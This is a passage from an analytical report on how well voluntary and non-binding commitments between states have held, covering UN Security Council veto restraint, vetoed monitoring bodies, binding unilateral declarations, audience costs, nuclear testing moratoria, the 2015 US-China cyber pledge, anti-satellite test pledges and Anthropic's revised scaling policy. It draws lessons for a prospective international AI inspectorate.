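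There are too few cases to show that any of these features made access last. The features tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate the effect of a quota from that of a narrow scope. Good relations may have produced both the well-designed rules and the willingness to follow them. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West when he accepted inspectors, while Khrushchev turned them away less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. New START had all four features, but they did not protect it from the effects of the war in Ukraine.

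An interruption in inspections could also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. American analysts could still estimate Russia's forces three years after the New START visits stopped, because missiles and submarines are large, slow to build and visible to satellites. If inspectors lost access to a data centre for three years, they might miss several generations of AI models.

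## Has voluntary restraint of the veto worked in the Security Council?

Voluntary restraint of the veto has made little visible difference in the UN Security Council. France and the United Kingdom have promised not to block action against mass atrocities, but both last used the veto in 1989, long before they made that promise. Russia, the United States and China have made no such promise and still use the veto. Russian vetoes ended the work of two monitoring bodies, one that investigated chemical attacks in Syria and one that tracked sanctions on North Korea. Other governments could only partly replace these bodies.

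### What a veto could do to an AI body

A Security Council resolution passes if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against it, though permanent members can't veto procedural decisions. No AI body depends on the Council today. A future inspectorate might, because only the Council can impose sanctions that every UN member has to apply. It can also order a state to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq in 1991.

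If the Security Council were responsible for the body that checked the United States and China, either country could use its veto to stop the Council from creating the body, renewing its mandate or acting on its findings, without breaking any rule. Governments could avoid this by creating the body through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the Assembly can't compel states to do anything.

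Abolishing the veto would require all five permanent members to ratify a change to the UN Charter. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a New York research organisation that follows the Council's work, describes this as very unlikely in the near future. The major powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. At the 1945 conference, US senator Tom Connally told delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft. Washington and Beijing would probably make a similar demand of any AI body with real powers.

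The Charter requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted 16 failures to comply from 1952 to 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. The rule does not apply to coercive measures such as sanctions, and the Charter does not define "party to a dispute". In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would define the term, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). Members have mostly ignored this binding rule, so a voluntary one seems unlikely to do better.

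### The two pledges of 2015

French officials began to think about restraint in using the veto in 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council, where it feared a Russian and perhaps a Chinese veto. In 2012, five small states proposed an Assembly resolution asking the Council's permanent members to explain their vetoes and not to block action against atrocities. The permanent members strongly opposed it, and the small states withdrew it. By 2015, the war in Syria had killed more than 250,000 people and Russia had vetoed four draft resolutions about it, which renewed interest in the idea of restraint.

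France and Mexico launched a political declaration that August. It proposes that the permanent five agree, collectively and voluntarily, not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. France made the pledge on its own the same year. The French Foreign Ministry's *UN* (2025) reports 107 supporting countries as of March 2025, and the total was the same a year later.

Support for the French-Mexican initiative then grew quickly. Eleven African countries joined in May 2026, bringing the total to 118, as Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto* (2026) reports. *Mexico and France Agree to Insist on Initiative to Limit the Veto* (Saldaña, 2026) puts the total at 120 in July. On 21 September Britain became the second permanent member to join, and the total reached 128, according to Fakti.bg's *Mexico and France want an end to the veto on mass atrocities* (2026).

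That is one country short of two-thirds of the UN's members, a threshold France had hoped to reach before the Assembly's September meeting. Reaching that threshold would have no legal effect, because even a resolution adopted by a two-thirds majority would not be binding. Gulf News' *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes* reports that officials hope instead to make such vetoes politically harder.

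The other pledge of 2015 is a code of conduct from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, 27 small and medium-sized states that campaign for a more accountable Council. States that accept the code promise to support timely and decisive action against genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and not to vote against a credible draft resolution for that purpose. The code covers both current and potential Council members, which has some practical value because elected members can also defeat a draft by denying it nine votes. In March 2026, 130 member states supported the code, as did the Holy See and Palestine.

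| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 | Any after 1989? | French-Mexican declaration | ACT code | Co-sponsored the 2022 Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) | 155 | Yes | No | No | No |
| United States | 94 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 30 | No | Yes, since September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| China (including Taiwan's government until 1971) | 21 | Yes | No | No | No |
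| France | 18 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Security Council Report's veto totals show that only three countries have vetoed anything since 1989. They are also the only three permanent members that have accepted neither pledge. This is discouraging for AI, because they include the two states whose restraint would matter most.

### The word "credible"

A UN official told Security Council Report that Britain accepted the ACT code only after its drafters added the word "credible". Britain probably feared drafts that claimed to prevent atrocities but served some other political aim. That fear was reasonable, because without the word a hostile government could write an unworkable resolution, put "genocide" in the title and accuse Britain of breaking its promise by voting no.

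However, each state decides for itself which drafts are credible. The ACT Group's *Explanatory Note on a Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2015) also leaves each state to assess whether the situation involves the crimes in question, and no procedure triggers the code. A government that wanted to vote no could therefore say that the crimes had not been established, or that the draft was not credible. It could also call the draft premature, and so neither timely nor decisive. Other governments might find this unconvincing, but they would have trouble showing that the government had broken its pledge.

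The code includes a partial remedy. The UN Secretary-General can bring a situation to the Council's attention, and states promise to take that assessment fully into account. This helps establish whether atrocities are happening, but the Secretary-General has no role in judging draft resolutions. France has considered going further by letting the Secretary-General refer cases to the Council at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states from different regions. The declaration it launched with Mexico does not include this.

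An earlier proposal had an even wider exemption. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada asked the permanent members not to veto military intervention to protect civilians when the majority supported it, unless their "vital state interests" were involved. An AI pledge with a similar exemption would cover almost nothing, since the United States and China could each plausibly claim that any inspection of their leading data centres affected a vital interest.

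Governments still disagree about such wording. In September 2025 the Assembly called on states to refrain from "measures impeding action" against atrocities. Many states had wanted the text to mention the veto, but some permanent members resisted and the word was left out.

### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, which requires a debate after a veto but does not ask states to refrain from using one. The Assembly's president must call the debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first.

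Liechtenstein led the effort, and 83 states co-sponsored the resolution, including France, Britain and the United States. Those three had little to lose by supporting it. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and vetoed a draft resolution about the invasion, so a rule that drew attention to vetoes was likely to embarrass Moscow. France and Britain were not using their vetoes. American vetoes mostly concerned Israel, and the Assembly was already debating Israel and the Palestinians in an emergency session that it had first called in 1997.

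The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. Nine followed Russian vetoes, two of them cast jointly with China, and four followed American ones. The resolution does not oblige a state to explain its veto, but Security Council Report found that every state that cast one had spoken. This is the clearest success among the three initiatives. Even governments that care little for the Assembly's opinion apparently prefer to defend themselves rather than let only their critics speak. A duty to explain may be worth copying for AI.

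Cases where the debate changed what a government did next are harder to find. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries into Syria, and the Council then agreed on a compromise. Denmark told the Assembly that the united voice of the ten elected members may have helped. But the Council had reached the compromise before the Assembly met, so at most the prospect of a debate played a part. A year later Russia vetoed another draft on the same aid, although all ten elected members supported it.

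The American vetoes on Gaza are a slightly better case. The United States vetoed a ceasefire draft on 20 February 2024. The General Assembly debated the veto on 4 and 5 March, and the Security Council's elected members made their first joint statement there. On 25 March the United States abstained on another ceasefire draft, allowing it to pass. The debate may have contributed to the abstention, but the Biden administration was under much stronger pressure at home and from its allies. The United States vetoed another Gaza draft that November and two more in 2025.

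Governments that speak after a veto generally justify it. UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reports that on 7 April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the safety of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which 11 members supported. Nine days later China's ambassador told the General Assembly that the veto "stands on the right side of history", according to the United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*. Russia has argued in these debates that the veto is useful because it forces Council members to compromise, and that many vetoes happen because rivals push a draft to a vote to make their opponent look bad.

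### Have vetoes become rarer?

Vetoes have become more common since France, Mexico and the ACT group began their campaigns. The table uses Security Council Report's counts, which include vetoed amendments, and yearly averages calculated from those counts.

| Period | Vetoes | Drafts vetoed | Vetoes a year | Drafts vetoed a year | Drafts vetoed a year, without Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2014 (25 years) | 36 | 30 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
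| 2015–2024 (10 years) | 47 | 37 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The number of vetoes a year more than tripled. Part of the rise came from the Syrian war, the subject of 14 of the 37 drafts vetoed in the later period, but the rate of vetoes on other subjects also more than doubled. In 2024, two years after the Assembly began its debates, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. There were four vetoes in 2025 and at least five in the first ten months of 2026.

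These figures rule out a large general effect, but they do not prove that the initiatives failed. Relations between the great powers were unusually good in the 1990s, when the Council had its fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, and they have since become much worse. Vetoes might have risen even faster without the campaigns. The two pledges also cover only atrocities, while the totals include votes on subjects such as weapons in space and new UN members.

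The record of the states that made the pledges provides little evidence of whether voluntary restraint works. France and Britain last used their vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. They had already gone almost 26 years without a veto when the 2015 pledges appeared. A pledge is tested only when the state that made it wants to break it, and there is no public sign that either country has wanted to. The United States often blocks drafts that its allies dislike, so France and Britain may not have had to decide whether to veto them.

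Veto counts also leave out threats. Diplomats speak of a "pocket veto" when they drop or weaken a draft because a permanent member has threatened to vote against it. Usually nobody records these threats, so France or Britain could have made them since 1989 without affecting the statistics. An AI power could block an inspectorate in the same way before anyone had written a proposal.

### The investigators of chemical attacks in Syria

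In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. OPCW inspectors could already determine whether an attack had happened, but they had no authority to name the attacker. By late 2016 the team had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack.

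The team's mandate lasted a year at a time. It was due to run out in November 2017, just after the team was to report on a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension on 24 October. Two days later the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate, and on 17 November it vetoed a Japanese draft to extend it by only 30 days, so the team had to close.

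Russia did not present this as a rejection of monitoring. It had argued in October that the Council should see the report before voting. After the report came out, Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and that nobody could be sure who had handled the samples. The investigators answered that a visit would have been too dangerous and that they had enough other evidence. Russia's own draft would have extended the mandate but ordered the investigators to look again at their findings. Only four members voted for it.

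Some of Russia's criticisms were valid, and a site visit would have made the report stronger. But these criticisms don't easily explain the last veto, because 30 more days would have given the Council time to negotiate better methods. The veto suggests Russia was mainly concerned about what the team would find, though it may also have expected its opponents to use the extra time only to demand another extension.

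Neither pledge would clearly have covered these votes, even if Russia had accepted both. Using sarin is a war crime, and naming those who used it might deter others. But Russia could still argue that investigating past attacks is not action to end or prevent new ones.

### The North Korea panel

The Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor its sanctions against North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. The panel eventually had eight members, including one from each permanent member of the Council. It never had access to North Korea. It worked from shipping records, satellite pictures and information from governments, and usually published two reports a year.

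On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia said the experts had come to serve Western interests, and that it would have accepted a renewal if the sanctions also had to be renewed each year. The panel had been examining reports that North Korea was sending Russia weapons for its war in Ukraine, which would break the sanctions. American and South Korean officials accused Moscow of closing the panel to hide the arms transfers.

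The Assembly debated the veto on 11 April, 19 days before the panel's mandate expired on 30 April. The Council therefore still had time to reverse the outcome after Russia had defended its vote before the whole UN membership. This makes the case an unusually direct test of whether the Assembly's debates can undo a veto. Russia did not change its position, and the panel closed.

The sanctions stayed in force because the Council had adopted them without an end date. Russia could not repeal them alone, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed the repeal. The veto protected the sanctions but not the people monitoring them, because only the monitors' mandate needed a new vote to continue. An AI inspectorate whose mandate expired every year would have the same weakness.

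### The substitutes

In June 2018 the members of the OPCW voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no veto in the OPCW. The new investigation team began work a year later. In 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and in January 2023 it also blamed the air force for the attack at Douma.

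Moving the task to the OPCW therefore worked fairly well, but slowly. The Douma attack came in April 2018, five months after the first team closed, and almost five years passed before the successor team named the attacker. Syria refused to let that team in. A new government began to cooperate only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

The OPCW can suspend a member's voting rights, as it did with Syria in 2021, but it can't impose sanctions. The earlier team reported directly to the Council, which can impose them, but this gave it little advantage in practice. In February 2017, while that team was still at work, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks.

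The General Assembly had created another body in December 2016, before the team's mandate ran out, to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria for later use in court. It can't prosecute anyone or force a government to hand over a suspect. But preserved evidence may become useful when a government changes, and an Assembly body that kept records of AI incidents could be useful in the same way.

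In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team for North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can use its members' intelligence and publish without Russia's approval. The UN panel did not have that freedom, and in 2018 the United States accused it of changing a report under Russian pressure.

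The eleven countries have no UN mandate. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, but it has made no such request for the new team. The team has no formal role in advising the Council's sanctions committee, and all its members are American allies or close partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings as one side's accusations. The panel's findings were harder to dismiss when Russian and Chinese experts had also signed them.

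A similar coalition would find AI harder to monitor. Sanctions monitors can learn much from ships, banks and satellites outside the target country, and the North Korea panel never relied on access to the country. A group of American partners might track chip shipments to China, but it could not see what the chips were computing. It is also unclear which countries with enough expertise would be willing to set up a substitute to monitor American companies if the United States blocked an inspectorate.

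### Two more votes in 2026

Vetoes affected monitoring again on 17 September 2026, when Russia and China blocked an American draft that would have let UN experts continue to monitor sanctions on Iran. The sanctions returned in 2025 under a procedure that the veto could not stop, and they remain in effect, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, gives the vote as 11 to 2, with two abstentions.

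The Assembly met on 1 October to discuss this veto. China blamed the dispute on the United States, which had left the 2015 nuclear deal and attacked Iran during negotiations. The European Union argued that the experts were needed more than ever. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said such debates "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council.

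On 30 October, Russia vetoed a US draft resolution that would have supported Morocco's claim to Western Sahara and closed the UN mission there in April 2027. Since 1991, the mission had monitored a truce between Morocco and the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the territory. Russia proposed extending the mission unchanged for a year, but its draft won three votes, with the United States against and 11 members abstaining. The mission's mandate expired on 31 October, as Lederer reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026).

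The Russian draft fell short of nine votes, so the United States did not need to veto it. Russia did use its veto, but the draft it blocked would have closed the mission six months later, and Russia, unlike the United States, had voted to keep the monitors. If both countries had made a pledge that covered only vetoes of monitoring bodies, only Russia would have appeared to break it.

The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* reports that the Assembly's president scheduled the required debate for 10 November. It cites local reports that a small UN team began winding down the mission on 1 November.

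## What holds a state to a pledge that is not legally binding?

Governments mostly keep non-binding pledges because they expect rivals to respond in kind if they break them, or because they don't much want to do what they gave up. Criticism at home and concern for reputation probably help, but courts almost never do. The largest nuclear powers have kept their voluntary halts to nuclear testing for about thirty years, as far as outsiders can tell. China's 2015 promise not to steal American trade secrets by hacking seems to have lasted two or three years.

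### When a public promise binds

A state that breaks a political commitment, such as France's or Britain's promise to restrain its use of the veto, does not breach a treaty. But a state can bind itself without a treaty by making a public declaration.

The leading case concerns French nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to order France to stop testing in the atmosphere. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. The Court told France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France held two more series of tests.

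In July 1974 the French president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric nuclear tests would be the last. His defence minister said in October that there would be none in 1975. ICJ (1974) held that these and similar statements, taken together, legally bound France. The judges therefore concluded, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to decide in Australia's case.

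Under this judgment, a public declaration binds the state that makes it if the state intends to be bound. The declaration can be oral, and no other state has to accept it or offer anything in return. But judges should read it narrowly if it limits the state's freedom of action. In June a French embassy had written that the tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". The Court gave weight to the fact that the defence minister left out this phrase in October and acknowledged the omission when someone pointed it out.

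Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate that a French statement fell far short of an undertaking, so the Court found a firmer promise than Australia thought it had received. Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, objected that Australia had mainly asked for a ruling that the tests were illegal, which the majority had avoided giving. *Word Made Law*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, points out that a decision against nuclear powers "might well have been ignored". The judges may therefore have welcomed a way to end the case, and the judgment is weak evidence that courts will usually treat a leader's words as binding.

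The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, turned this reasoning into ten guiding principles. Under these principles, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind a state because of the offices they hold, while other officials can do so only in fields where the state has authorised them. A declaration must be clear and specific to be binding. A state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

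Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would probably fail this test, because he is a treasury secretary who was speaking about the armed forces, and he described the commitment in three different ways in one interview.

A pledge that two rivals make together faces a further obstacle to being legally binding. In 1986 judges of the International Court of Justice held that Mali's president had not bound his country when he promised to accept a mediation commission's findings in a border dispute with Burkina Faso. They reasoned that the two governments could have signed an ordinary agreement but had not. The United States and China could also sign a treaty, so if they chose a joint statement instead, a judge would probably conclude that they did not mean to be bound.

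The powers could remove most of the doubt about whether a pledge is legally binding by stating in the text that it is not. The International Law Commission is drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements, and Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explains that a clause denying legal force would be "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The clause might not be enough if the rest of the text contradicted it, for example by sending disputes to a court. A document's title doesn't settle its status either, and judges have treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty.

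### Remedies and courts

Whether a promise is binding is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it, as Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, stressed. The table shows what legal force would add to a pledge.

| | Political commitment | Treaty or binding declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What other states can allege | A broken promise | A breach of international law |
| How they may respond | Protest, or take lawful but unfriendly steps such as ending talks | The same, plus countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful |
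| Compensation | None due | Due for damage caused |
| International court | No legal claim to bring | Available only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction |
| Withdrawal | At any time, at a political price | Under the treaty's rules or, for a declaration, not arbitrarily |

Great powers seldom accept a court's jurisdiction in advance. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it makes exceptions. In January 1974, France withdrew from the treaty that Australia was relying on in a case against it, while the case was still in progress. The United States ended its general acceptance after Nicaragua sued it in 1984. In 1986 the Court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting Nicaraguan rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment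 and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. Since the Council is the body that can enforce the Court's judgments, a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

Courts can hold a state only to what it promised. In 1995 France ended a three-year halt to nuclear testing and announced a series of underground explosions. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its earlier case against France. The judges refused by twelve votes to three, because the French promise covered only tests in the atmosphere. France has kept that promise since 1974, but it could do so without giving up nuclear testing because it was by then able to test underground.

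### Reciprocity, allies and routine

The repeated-game model relies on reciprocity, which restrains a government only if it values what it would lose when the other side stops cooperating. Reciprocity did not bring Russia back to the New START inspections.

Allies can press a government to make a promise and complain if it breaks one. In the late 1980s, West German politicians wanted NATO to remove its short-range nuclear missiles, because many of them would have exploded on German soil in a war. Countries that supply chipmaking equipment might have similar influence over an American AI pledge, because Washington needs their help with export controls. China has fewer close allies whose complaints would matter as much.

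Routine can help hold a state to a pledge, because once officials have built budgets and procedures around it, abandoning it takes work. Since 1992 the United States has maintained its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments instead of explosive tests. Its nuclear weapons agency has estimated that a fully instrumented underground test would take two to three years to prepare, so a president who ordered one might leave office before it happened. But a president could cancel an inspector's visa without any comparable delay. Voluntary measures are relatively easy to abandon, according to War on the Rocks, and Russia stopped taking part in the Vienna Document's exchanges of military information despite decades of practice.

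### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public statement. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured it in an experiment on more than a thousand American adults, who all read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the American president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to send troops and then failed to do so. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, the empty threat probably caused the difference.

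Real leaders, though, can explain why they broke a pledge. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that the public objected much less to a president backing down if he said new information had changed his mind. A president who turned Chinese inspectors away could cite new intelligence about spying, and voters would have no way to check it.

A promise to another country may also matter less to voters than the policy behind it. Stephen Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked Americans about trade restrictions and told some of them that the restrictions would break an international agreement. This affected the responses of people without firm views on trade, but mostly not those of people with firm views. Few voters are likely to have firm views on AI inspection, so a broken pledge might matter to them, but few may notice the breach.

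China has no competitive elections, but its leaders still pay attention to public opinion. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran survey experiments there about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that were not carried out. These findings may not carry over to a promise to admit foreigners. A Chinese or American leader who broke such a promise could claim to be defending the country against spies.

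There is also some evidence that leaders who break commitments lose standing abroad. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) found that leaders who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. The United States and China already expect little loyalty from each other, so their reputations probably matter more with third countries, which both want as customers for their AI.

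### Would they have done it anyway?

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states comply with most agreements because most require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that governments choose their promises carefully.

Researchers have tested this objection on a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, but each decides when to accept it. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) found that countries that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions, even after allowing for differences in their economies. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) also allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting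 the rule, such as a government's private intention to keep its markets open, and most of the effect disappeared. In reply, Simmons and Hopkins's *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and again found that the commitment made a difference.

The dispute is unresolved, and it concerns a binding rule with many member states. A political commitment between two rivals could well have a smaller effect, and there are too few such commitments to settle the question statistically. A promise that changes nobody's conduct may still be useful if only governments that intend to cooperate are willing to make it. But governments that intend to cheat will also sign if they expect not to be caught.

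In three of four well-known voluntary security pledges, governments mainly promised to give up things they no longer wanted much. The pledge on commercial hacking, in which China promised to stop something it valued, fared worst.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range, ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992, all without a treaty.

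At first, both governments had reason to keep their promises because they feared losing track of warheads in the Soviet republics. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. By May 1992 Russia had brought the tactical weapons back from the other republics, and in July Bush said that the American withdrawal was complete.

The promises quickly changed what both armed forces did, but nobody could verify the whole result because there were no inspections or agreed counts. Outside estimates of the original Soviet stock differed by thousands of warheads. From 2004 American officials said that Russia had not fully kept its promises, especially those covering its ground forces, while Russia maintained that it had made deep cuts. By then Russia's conventional forces had become much weaker than NATO's, so it had reason to value its remaining weapons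 more.

### The nuclear test moratoria

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, the United States in September 1992 and China in July 1996. Since the treaty banning all tests is not in force, the main restraint is each country's declared moratorium. The American moratorium began when Congress imposed a nine-month pause that President Bush did not want.

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). In January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a test since 1945. North Korea carried out the last one in September 2017, according to Lendon's *Good news* (2026).

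The moratoria have come under more pressure since the end of October 2025, when Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests, and that statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what Trump meant. A week after Trump's statement, Putin ordered his military to begin preparations. Neither country is known to have exploded a nuclear device since then.

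Outsiders can easily detect a large nuclear test but not a very small one. The international monitoring network is designed to pick up explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. In posts quoted by NDTV's *China Conducted Nuclear Tests A Week After Galwan Clash In 2020* (2026), he said China had muffled the explosion by decoupling. Decoupling means setting off the device inside a large underground chamber, which weakens the shock waves.

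His colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's test site, recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, said the station recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that the data were not enough to establish their cause. China called the charge unfounded and an excuse for American tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. If the charge is true, China has broken its moratorium, but the public evidence does not settle whether it is true.

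The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Better detection would make the testing moratoria harder to break in secret.

It is less clear whether the moratoria restrain countries that want to test. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests by the time it stopped, so it had a great deal of data to rely on. China had carried out only 45 and probably gave up more. Specialists in Losey's *Experts* (2025) warn that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Washington therefore has a selfish reason to keep its promise. Beijing also seems to value the credit. China Daily's *Holding the line* (July 2026) marked thirty years of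 the Chinese moratorium by praising its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

Russia has openly made its restraint on nuclear testing depend on what the United States does. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. By September 2026, Kommersant was describing the moratorium as in question because of the American government's approach. On 15 November, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged nuclear states to respect their moratoria strictly but thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. He said Russia would respond to a new test with proportionate countermeasures (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

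Such warnings help to deter a first nuclear test, but they would also make that test more damaging if it happened. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that any resumption of nuclear testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

### Commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for state purposes. Pressure for it came mainly from the United States, which had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was considering sanctions on Chinese companies in the weeks before the summit.

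Hackers leave traces in their victims' networks, so private security firms could observe some of what followed. The firm FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye linked it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, American threats and the agreement itself. The remaining groups may also have become more skilled and harder to detect.

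The improvement did not last. In November 2018, during the US-China trade war, a senior US National Security Agency official said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies for Chinese intelligence. China denied the accusations.

The record is consistent with a government that holds back from theft while it fears punishment and resumes when relations get worse anyway. It doesn't prove this, because the indictments, the military reforms and the pledge came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. The pledge also left room for denial, because investigators who traced a theft to Chinese intelligence would still have to show that its purpose was commercial.

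### Destructive anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. More than thirty countries have since made similar promises. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make such a promise, by 155 votes to nine, with Russia and China among those against.

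A breach of the American promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests would be easy to observe, because radars in several countries track debris in orbit. No country appears to have conducted such a test since the promise was made. But the United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and its military already had good reasons to avoid creating debris. The other three countries that have shot down satellites (Russia, China and India) have not joined. The promise still allows the United States to develop and keep the weapons, and to test them without hitting anything. It has helped to spread a norm, mostly among countries that lacked such weapons, but it has not yet been seriously tested.

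### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company's pledge offers a limited comparison. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

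Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

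Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed limits, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. A harsher criticism is that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause is worth little if it applies only when little would be lost by pausing. Anthropic could reply that it changed the policy openly, and that keeping a promise it had come to think harmful would have helped nobody.

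The comparison between companies and states has limits. A government can make rules for all the companies in its territory, although the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, as Anthropic's promise was. Anthropic also made its promise alone, so it could not respond to a rival's breach by withdrawing something the rival valued. A mutual pledge between Washington and Beijing would avoid that weakness. But if either came to believe that the other was pulling ahead or cheating, it could justify obstruction with much the same argument that Anthropic used.

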